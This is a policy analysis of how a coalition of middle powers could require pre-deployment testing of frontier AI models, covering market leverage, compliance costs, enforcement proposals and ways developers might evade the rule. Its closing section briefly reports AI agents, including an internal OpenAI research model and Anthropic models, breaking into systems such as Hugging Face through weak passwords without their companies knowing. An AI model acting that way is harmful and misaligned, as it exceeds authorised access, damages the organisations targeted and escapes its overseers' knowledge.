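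But this record covers only developers that chose to take part. A careless company, or one with something to hide, has the most reason to refuse. Customers could pressure it by treating the lack of a test as a warning sign, but only if they knew which models an institute had tested and what it had found. Competition also makes promises harder to keep. A developer that waits three weeks for a test may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would have preferred a rule that made everyone wait.

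Few other countries could repeat Britain's success. If Kenya set up an institute, OpenAI would gain much less from working with it than from working with the British one, and would lose almost nothing by refusing. Kenya would do better to rely on a joint institute or on access to British results.

The White House's September 2026 request to withhold new models showed that even Britain's access was fragile. A British testing law could not have forced the US government to allow access, but it could have kept an untested model off the British market. Under the voluntary arrangement, Britain could only lobby Washington and the companies.

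## How would a coalition enforce testing, and how much leverage would it have?

A coalition would enforce testing mainly by keeping untested models off its members' markets. Whether a developer accepted the test would depend on how much it earned in those markets, how long the test delayed a launch and what its home state might do to it for cooperating. Norway, Kenya and Singapore alone would probably have too little to offer a company such as OpenAI. A coalition that included the whole European Union would have a real chance of getting the company to comply, unless the American government made it illegal to take the test. Excluding models could also harm the coalition's members, because their own hospitals, banks and ministries use them.

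### Four proposals

Of the main proposals for enforcing AI standards across borders, two put pressure on governments and two on companies.

In the 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues, an International AI Organization would certify countries. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above about 10^24 calculations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Its own regulator would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would not see most of their secrets. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

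If a country refused to take part, members would ban imports of its AI products and of goods whose supply chains used its AI. They could also stop selling it advanced chips. In the strictest version, a member that did not apply these bans would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues expect this to make enforcement the default, because avoiding it would take a government political effort. They also warn that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

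Aviation already works partly like this. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach such penalties mainly to rules they already support.

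The plan would work much better if the United States joined. If it stayed out, Norway would have to threaten to exclude every American model at once, along with many goods made with their help, and few people would believe the threat.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much heavier pressure on governments. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop such AI from being built. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Its members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out. If one of those states worked towards superintelligence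 anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other steps to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues think almost every other country would join their plan once the United States and China had. A testing coalition could not copy the plan, because it would start with the other countries and try to influence those two. It could use the plan's idea of withholding something outsiders need, but it controls much less of the supply.

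In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers (countries with some international influence that are not superpowers) put pressure on AI companies by making access to their combined markets depend on shared safety requirements. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that these would include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. LaForge and Orr named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants, and want a common agenda ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. A developer that refused would lose access to those markets, but one that agreed could comply without its government joining any agreement.

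In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test AI models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would pay for it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. According to TechCentral, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

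At first, nothing would happen to a developer that refused. Later it would lose access to the American market, but that would matter much less to a Chinese company with few American customers. Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to take part. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. A mandatory version may be far off. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said "there will not be an FDA for AI".

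| Proposal | Who has to comply? | What follows a refusal? | Could it work without the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Governments, which then regulate their companies | Import bans and possibly chip export bans | Poorly, because willing American developers could not qualify |
| Scher and colleagues | Governments, under American and Chinese leadership | Chip controls, then sanctions or disruption | No |
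| LaForge and Orr | Developers that want to sell in the members' markets | Loss of those markets | Yes |
| Hassabis | Developers, voluntarily at first | Nothing at first, later loss of the American market | No, but a coalition could accept its tests |

LaForge and Orr's approach is the best starting point for a coalition without the home states, because a developer can meet the condition without its home state's help. Hassabis's plan would give foreign governments no say in which models reach them, as TechCentral points out for Africa. The plan could still help them if the American body tested thoroughly and shared its results.

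### A workable agreement

A common market condition needs rules about who tests, where and how quickly. One version would work like this:

1. Each member passes the same law, which forbids anyone to offer a frontier model on its territory until a shared institute has cleared it.
2. The developer appoints a representative in one member state and deposits money there to cover possible fines.
3. The representative notifies the institute of a new model at least 30 days before launch and sends it the developer's own test results.
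4. The institute accepts an equivalent test from the home state or arranges its own at a secure site.
5. The institute clears the model or refuses it, with written reasons, and every national regulator applies the decision.
6. If the developer or its government blocks the test, the model stays off the market in every member state.

The coalition members' laws need to be identical because developers would look for differences to exploit. If Kenya defined a frontier model more narrowly than Norway did, a company could launch a model in Kenya without testing it, and Norwegian customers could still find ways to use it. The deposit would fix a weakness in the EU's arrangement, where a developer's representative does not have to pay the developer's fines.

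The 30-day limit, which matches Hassabis's, would address some of the American concern about a foreign veto, because the developer could launch if the institute missed the deadline. But the 30 days should start only when the testers have the access they need. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by delaying access.

The institute's experts would decide about individual models. The members would set the standards by majority vote, since a consensus rule would give each of them a veto. Trager and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A coalition could similarly keep seats open for the United States and China. The empty seats would have no legal effect, but they would make it harder for either government to complain of being excluded.

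Most tests should take place on the developer's computers, to limit the risk of theft. If that is impossible, the coalition could use a single guarded site with vetted staff and no internet connection. Trager and colleagues warn that governments may try to use inspections to obtain another country's technology, as some are thought to have done through the IAEA. The agreement could reduce that risk by letting developers object to individual testers and by making it a crime in every member state to pass on what testers learn.

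If the coalition accepted the home state's tests, it would save time and weaken the objection that it was duplicating American work. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, already forbids countries in its certification system to repeat one another's tests. The White House accord may produce something the coalition could accept. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the White House, the six companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

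The coalition should accept such an audit only if the auditor also tested the model's capabilities and the institute could see the results. The two home states may also be developing methods together. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent said they would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If the two governments agreed on methods, the coalition could adopt the useful ones, and neither could easily call them unreasonable.

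### If the home state punishes one member

The United States might respond by putting tariffs on Kenya alone, hoping it would leave the coalition. Each of the other members would be tempted to stay out of the dispute, so they would need to agree beforehand on what they would do. Trager and colleagues' idea of automatic enforcement could help here too. The agreement could require every member to pay into a fund as soon as an independent panel found that a home state had punished one of them over the testing rule.

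Compensation would probably protect small countries under economic pressure better than retaliation would. A coalition that included the whole EU would have an economy more than 200 times the size of Kenya's, so it could easily compensate Kenya for a tariff on its goods. Retaliatory tariffs would raise prices for consumers in member countries and might lead to a wider trade war. A 2023 EU law allows the EU to respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on services and public contracts, but it protects only the EU and its members.

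No fund could make up for a weaker American commitment to defend Estonia, and many of the Call's other signatories also rely on the United States for protection. A member in that position might need to be excused from joining any retaliation, as long as it kept the testing rule.

The agreement should also not take effect until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it was ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it covered. A similar minimum would keep the first few members from facing a home state alone, but it might also delay testing for years, because each government could wait for the others.

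### When would a developer comply?

A developer that cares only about profit will accept the test if the profit from selling in the coalition is greater than the cost of complying:

s × R × m > T + D + H

Here R is the developer's yearly revenue, s is the coalition's share of it and m is the profit margin. T is the cost of the test, D is the cost of the delay and H is the penalty the developer expects from its home state. The margin m should be the margin on extra sales, because the developer pays for training whether or not it sells in Norway, so even a company that loses money overall can have a high m.

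Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, 30 percent of it in the coalition, with a 40 percent profit margin. Suppose also that the test costs $50 million and the delay costs $500 million. These numbers are illustrative. The coalition's market is worth 0.3 × $50 billion × 0.4, or $6 billion a year in profit. The test and the delay together cost $0.55 billion, so the developer gains by complying as long as the expected penalty for doing so is below $5.45 billion.

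The coalition's share depends on who joins. The table keeps the other numbers the same and assumes that each country's share of the developer's revenue matches its share of the world economy, based on rounded International Monetary Fund estimates for 2024:

| Members | Share of world economy | Yearly profit at stake | Compliance pays if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Kenya and Singapore | 1% | $0.2bn | It does not pay, even without a penalty |
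| The 20 countries in the Call at its launch | 15% | $3bn | $2.45bn |
| Those countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | $5bn | $4.45bn |
| All of these plus Britain, Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil | 40% | $8bn | $7.45bn |

Real revenue is less evenly spread. AI developers have published little about their sales by country, but older technology companies give some idea. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 49 percent of its 2024 revenue in the United States, 29 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 16 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and 6 percent in the rest of the Americas. Microsoft earned about 51 percent of its revenue in the United States in the year to June 2025.

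If a frontier developer had Alphabet's split between American and foreign revenue, earned nothing in China, and earned the rest of its foreign revenue in proportion to the size of each economy, a coalition that included the whole EU would account for about 22 percent of its revenue. At that share, the developer would earn $4.4 billion in profit from the coalition, and H could be at most $3.85 billion. A 30 percent share would therefore be optimistic unless the coalition also included Britain or some large Asian economies.

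Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes Britain's absence from the Call and argues that Britain should help coordinate the middle powers and take a leading role on AI security. British customers would add only about 3 percentage points to the coalition's share, worth about $0.66 billion in the example. Britain's AI Security Institute would contribute much more, because its experienced testers, whom developers already know, could speed up testing and so reduce D.

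Delay matters most for small coalitions. If delay costs the developer $500 million, a coalition's markets must provide at least 2.75 percent of the developer's revenue for compliance to be profitable. If the institute tested the model while the developer was running its own final checks, the delay might cost almost nothing, and 0.25 percent would be enough. Norway, Kenya and Singapore could then persuade a developer to comply, provided it expected no penalty from its home state.

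### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation probably overstates a coalition's leverage at first, because customers would keep access to the developer's older models. If OpenAI refused a test for a new model, Norwegians could keep paying for the one they already had until a rival offered something better. If only a fifth of the developer's profit in the coalition depended on selling the newest model in its first year, the amount at stake would fall from $6 billion to $1.2 billion, and H would have to stay below $0.65 billion. The coalition could suspend the older models after a refusal, but that would hurt its own customers much more.

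The limit on H also depends on the number of launches. If a developer launched four frontier models a year and each had to be tested and delayed, the yearly cost would be $2.2 billion, and the limit on H would fall to $3.8 billion even if the developer's whole profit in the coalition were at stake. A coalition could lower that cost by testing minor updates lightly or not at all.

The home state's penalty is the hardest number to estimate because developers have to guess how likely it is. If a company saw a 10 percent chance of losing $20 billion, the expected penalty, H, would be $2 billion. The Fable 5 order gives a rough idea of a severe but temporary penalty. In the example, an 18-day shutdown of all the developer's models would cost it about $1 billion in profit, which is less than it would lose in a 30 percent market if the whole $6 billion were at stake.

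A lasting US ban on the developer's foreign sales would outweigh what it gained by accepting the test. If half the developer's revenue came from abroad, the ban would cost it $10 billion a year, including the sales it had accepted the test to protect. The United States would also lose exports and tax revenue, so the threat might not be credible. But if the United States made taking the test a crime, the coalition would have to negotiate with the American government instead of the company.

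Developers also care about things other than profit. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy advocate who had recently visited California told a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa that many people working on frontier models were worried about the pace and wanted middle powers to step in. The meeting's rules kept the speaker anonymous, and employees do not decide when their companies launch a model. Still, managers who already want more testing may welcome a requirement that also applies to their competitors.

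### Chips and chip-making equipment

Some coalition members supply things that American developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and those machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the Call.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends finding this kind of leverage and argues that it would be valuable in almost every plausible future for AI. Forethought, a research group, describes a possible bargain in which American allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier models. Forethought notes that the bargain's main weakness is that the United States might back out once it had much more powerful AI.

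Withholding chip-making machines would be a slow and clumsy way to get one model tested. OpenAI could keep using the chips it had, and ASML and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose business before OpenAI was affected. The United States could also retaliate. Its foreign direct product rule covers some chip-making equipment, as Brookings points out, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American light sources.

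Some of the Call's signatories have also promised to protect these supply chains. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration calling for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions", according to VOA. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the Call. If the Netherlands withheld machines to force a test, the United States could ask all three to oppose the move.

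Restricting chip equipment exports would be more useful for deterring a home state than for punishing a company that missed a test, which would be disproportionate. The Dutch government could warn that it would reconsider export licences if Washington cut off its allies' access to AI, a threat serious enough to justify that response.

### Data centres and cloud services

When a developer runs its models on servers near Dublin, Irish officials can inspect them if Irish law allows it. Coalition members could make testing a condition of new building permits or electricity connections for large AI data centres.

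Requiring testing as a condition of using members' data centres would work best while a developer was short of computing power and could not easily move its work elsewhere. A company with spare servers in Texas could stop using its servers in Ireland, although it might still have to pay for them. A country that wanted data centre investment might offer easier terms than its neighbours, so the members would need a common rule. The United Arab Emirates would have less freedom than most because its data centres need American chips, whose export the US government controls.

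Cloud companies are easier to reach. Many businesses use frontier models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which have subsidiaries and property across Europe. A coalition could forbid them to offer untested models to local customers, much as the United States barred app stores from distributing TikTok. The rule would also affect a developer with no local office if its customers used these services. But coalition members depend on the same three companies for much of their other computing, so a threat to suspend the companies' cloud business would not be credible.

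### Public purchasing and liability

A coalition whose members could not agree on a sales ban might start by buying only tested models for government use, but this would give it much less leverage. If governments accounted for a tenth of the developer's sales in the coalition, refusing the test would lose the developer $0.6 billion in yearly profit, barely more than the $0.55 billion that the test and the delay would cost. Almost any penalty from the home state would then make complying less profitable than refusing.

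A government's purchasing requirements could influence other buyers. Banks and insurers might copy them because they would find it hard to defend using a model that hospitals had rejected. The requirements would then cover more than the government's own spending, though nobody can know in advance how much more.

Members could also make developers liable for serious harm from an untested model without requiring victims to prove carelessness. A 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion would add $100 million a year to the expected cost of refusing testing. That is less than the assumed cost of delay, so liability alone would rarely persuade a developer to wait. Compulsory insurance might have more effect, since insurers would want test results before offering cover at a reasonable price.

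### Can members do without the models?

A ban would also hurt the members. In the example, their customers spend $15 billion a year on the developer's models, which are presumably worth more than that to them. If the models are worth $22.5 billion, losing them would leave the customers $7.5 billion worse off, while the developer would lose $6 billion in profit. If customers could switch to a tested rival that was 90 percent as valuable at the same price, they would lose only $2.25 billion, and the developer would still lose $6 billion.

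The coalition's leverage depends on how far the best model is ahead of the alternatives, a gap Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, members lose little by refusing an untested model. If one company or country moves far ahead, its models may be both the most dangerous to release untested and the hardest to go without. A coalition would find it easier to set up its rule while several developers have similarly capable models.

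At the moment, other countries depend on the United States more than it depends on them. According to Winter-Levy, Anthropic had extended Claude Mythos Preview access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the June order cut foreigners off from the company's newer models. Some British policymakers worry that Washington has a "kill switch" over technology their country relies on, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Britain nevertheless announced a new military AI partnership with the United States on 22 September.

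Many governments also depend on American approval to buy the chips they need. The United States has organised suppliers and partners into a group called Pax Silica, which, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute, makes access to computing power conditional on geopolitical alignment. China set up a rival organisation in July with 29 founding governments. Kazakhstan joined both groups, as RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports, and later signed the Call for Control. Kazakhstan may see no conflict between these memberships, but either superpower could use its group's benefits to pull the country away from a testing coalition.

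Rivalry between the United States and China could also help the members. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing's offer to poorer countries while the G7 was still discussing who should get access to American models. If Washington forbade American companies to take a test, some members might turn to tested Chinese models, which American officials would dislike. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes this competition for markets as a source of leverage for countries such as India. That leverage would be much weaker if China blocked the tests too.

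Sceptics think middle powers overestimate their position. An AI policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and concluded that Canada needed a coalition. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks it is unrealistic to pursue leverage and global governance, and that safety advocates in these countries should work on making the use of AI go well at home.

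Leicht accepts that rules about market entry differ legally from rules about development, but argues that the difference matters less in practice because developers cannot build a wholly separate product for each market. If he is right, a Norwegian test would also cover the model sold in Chicago, which partly supports the coalition's case but also strengthens the American objection to a foreign veto.

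Leicht would prefer allied democracies to build their own frontier models, which according to Reed would cost about $500 billion over four years. For a coalition of the Call's first signatories and the rest of the EU, that would be slightly less than half a percent of output each year. Having such a model would make it easier for the coalition to refuse other models, but it would take years to build, and the coalition would have to test it as strictly as it tested OpenAI's.

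Members could reduce their dependence sooner by requiring hospitals, banks and ministries to be able to switch between at least two tested models. In separate advice on relying on a superpower, Chatham House recommends written agreements that guarantee access and specify when either side may suspend it. It also recommends having enough local expertise to evaluate foreign systems. A coalition could ask the United States for such a guarantee in return for recognising American tests. Washington could still break it, but members would at least know which services they could not safely base on a single American model.

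## How could a developer escape the testing requirement?

A developer that does not want its model tested could stay out of the coalition's market, publish the model's parameters for anyone to copy, or let other companies supply users in member states. Since 2023, several AI companies have withdrawn products because of other rules, and some returned within weeks after accepting the regulator's terms. Publishing the parameters is much harder to counter, and many Chinese developers already do it.

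### Leaving the market

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated a possible breach of privacy law. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and refunded its Italian subscribers, according to iubenda, a company that sells compliance software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company deferred to the Italian government but thought OpenAI was following all privacy laws.

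On 12 April the regulator listed its conditions and set a 30 April deadline (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI met the conditions, and the service returned on 28 April (Fortune, 2023). The changes were cheap. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a fuller privacy policy, opt-out forms for the use of personal data in training, and a way to have inaccurate information erased.

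Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. A Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become responsible for the company, according to the trade site ActuIA. The fine achieved less than OpenAI's earlier four-week loss of its Italian users.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Indonesia let it back after three weeks, once Musk's company X Corp had promised in writing to prevent such abuse, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*. The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* reported that officials said they would check the changes and could suspend the service again. Other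 governments were also criticising Grok at the time, so the two blocks may not fully explain X Corp's promise.

In 2024 Meta refused to release in the EU its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* shows that the licences for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 all withhold the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta did bring its AI assistant to Europe in 2025, months later than planned and at first only for text.

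DeepSeek did not comply, and it only partly left Italy. ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025) reports that its app disappeared from the Italian stores on 29 January 2025. The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, issued its order a day later. The company said it had removed the app itself. But Italians could still reach its website, and the regulator treated this as proof that DeepSeek was offering them a service, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) lists the measure as still in force.

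In the latest case, which concerns competition law, Apple said in June 2026 that it would not offer Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU because the Digital Markets Act would make it give rival assistants access to users' private data (Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*). Europeans can still use it on Macs. In October, Heute's *Apple-KI* cited a Bloomberg journalist's view that a European launch would come in late March 2027 at best. Apple's talks with the EU were reportedly going better by early November, but mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* suggests that Apple may have blamed the EU partly because the product was unfinished.

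| Product and place | Time away | Who gave way? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks | OpenAI, on most points |
| Multimodal Llama models in the EU, from 2024 | No end date | Neither side |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy, from 2025 | No recorded end | Neither side |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Three weeks | X Corp |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads, from 2026 | Unresolved in early November | Neither side so far |

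The companies that came back had been asked for fairly little. Pre-deployment testing requires more of a developer, because outsiders would examine the model itself and might find a reason to stop the launch.

Such withdrawals are less common than the publicity suggests. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, usually data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

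Britain's data protection law is much like the EU's, and GovAI attributes the EU's longer delays to tougher enforcement and to regulators being slow to explain how the law applied to AI. A coalition could therefore lose fewer models by publishing exactly what its test covers, how long it takes and what counts as failing. It should also apply the rule in every member state at once. OpenAI could do without Italy for a month, but leaving a market that included the whole EU would cost it far more than the test in most of the cases calculated earlier.

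If the developer leaves the market to avoid testing, the rule still keeps its untested model out, but customers who miss the model may blame their own governments.

### Publishing the parameters

When a Kenyan company uses a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can cut it off, and Kenya can threaten OpenAI with the loss of a customer. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, because the company can download a copy and run it on its own computers without paying the developer or telling anyone. No authority can recall that copy, and users can retrain it to remove the safeguards with far less computing power than the original training took.

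A developer that publishes its model is still subject to EU law. According to Freshfields, putting a model in a public repository is one way to place it on the EU market. But if the developer has no European office and earns nothing from European users, the threat of a fine or sales ban gives it little reason to wait for a test.

To escape the requirement by releasing its models openly, OpenAI would have to give away the product it sells. Many Chinese developers already release their models this way. TechCentral reported in July 2026 that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, had released the company's latest model openly, arguing that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. His argument has some merit, since outside researchers can study a published model and defenders can use it too. But a developer cannot correct mistakes in copies on other people's computers, whereas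 it can correct a model on its own servers within hours.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. TechCentral describes DeepSeek and Zhipu as "closing in on frontier-class capabilities" but gives no figure. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months, based on benchmark scores. The gap may have changed since, and benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model trained to do well on them.

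Suppose downloadable models still trail closed ones by three months, and a coalition refuses a closed model in March because it is too good at breaking into hospital networks. By June, anyone might be able to download a model about as good at it. The test would have given hospitals a useful three months' warning, but would not have kept the capability from criminals for long. A one-year gap would give hospitals much more time to repair their systems.

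Members can still regulate the companies that help an open-weight model reach its users. *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a post on Durner's blog, notes that Hugging Face, which hosts models for others, blocked downloads of the multimodal Llama 3.2 models in the EU at Meta's request. A coalition could order a host to block downloads of an untested model. People could still find copies on file-sharing sites, but most businesses would not want to get their software there.

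The EU already pressures such intermediaries. Its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and that day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

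A ban on cloud companies offering untested models would cover ready-made copies. Policing a customer who rents ordinary computing power and installs the model privately would be much harder, because the cloud company may not know what the customer is running.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model may also become responsible for the modified version under EU law. The Commission generally expects this only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Few companies would come close to that with a frontier model, so a coalition would still have to ban businesses such as banks and hospitals from using untested models, adapted or not.

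The coalition's best response is probably to test open-weight models itself as soon as they are released. Its institute could download a model and remove the safeguards, which is more access than it usually has to closed models. If the model passed, banks and hospitals could use it, so a Chinese developer that sells support or cloud services would have some reason to submit its next model early. Hosts and regulated businesses would have to drop any model that failed.

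This would protect law-abiding users from an unsafe product, but it would do little to stop criminals, who would keep their copies. To keep a dangerous model from criminals, someone has to examine it before publication, and only the developer or its home state can ensure that.

### Supplying users through someone else

A developer could also refuse the test, stop selling in Norway and still earn money from Norwegians through a foreign company that builds the model into its own product. Meta's licence terms show how this might work. They bar European companies from building products with the multimodal Llama models, but they allow an American company to build one and sell it in Europe, even if staff in its European office do the work.

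Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company in Chicago, which builds it into a program and sells the program in Madrid. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the developer is normally responsible for the model. But if it has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the software company takes over the developer's duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This exception would probably be hard for Meta to use, because Meta expressly allows such sales.

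The software company in Chicago may be unable to meet those duties, since it lacks the training records and a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Under a testing rule, that would help the coalition, because the company could not get the model cleared without the developer's help and so could not lawfully sell the program in a member state.

Product safety law has long used importers to enforce rules on foreign products. An EU company that imports toys must check that the foreign manufacturer has carried out the required safety assessment, and officials can fine the importer if the manufacturer is out of reach. The AI Act will apply a similar rule to importers of high-risk AI systems. But when a Norwegian company uses a foreign model over the internet, there may be no importer. The coalition's law would have to treat the first company to offer the service locally as the importer,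 or put the duty on the business that uses it.

A duty on business users would also apply when a business runs a model through a foreign subsidiary. If a Norwegian bank had its New York subsidiary run an untested model and send the answers to Oslo, the regulator could hold the bank responsible for using those answers in its Norwegian business. Supervisors inspect banks' supplier records, so a large bank would find this hard to hide. A small design studio could hide it more easily, but an untested model there would usually matter less.

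Individual users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. According to the professional association ISACA, OpenAI's block in Italy relied on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Someone in Italy could therefore use a VPN to appear to be in Switzerland.

A developer has other clues to a customer's location, such as the country that issued their payment card or telephone number. Developers can also choose to screen customers by ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by firms from China and some other countries, even if those companies operate elsewhere.

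A coalition could require developers to take reasonable steps of this kind and fine those that advertise a way around the block or ignore payments from thousands of Norwegian cards, but it should not expect to stop everyone. A student who uses a VPN to write an essay with an untested model does little harm, but people who want a model for an attack are among those with the strongest reason to get around the block.

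### Harm from a model never offered there

Even if the coalition closed all these gaps, member countries could still be harmed by a model never offered to their citizens. A criminal could lawfully buy access to the model outside the coalition and use it to engineer a disease that spreads to member countries.

A developer could escape a rule that only restricts sales by using its model internally and not selling it. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI found in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models.

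A market state may not find out about such an incident. In November 2026 Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Anthropic found its models' three break-ins only after OpenAI's case prompted it to review more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The models got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login, weaknesses the organisations could have fixed themselves whether or not anyone had tested the models.
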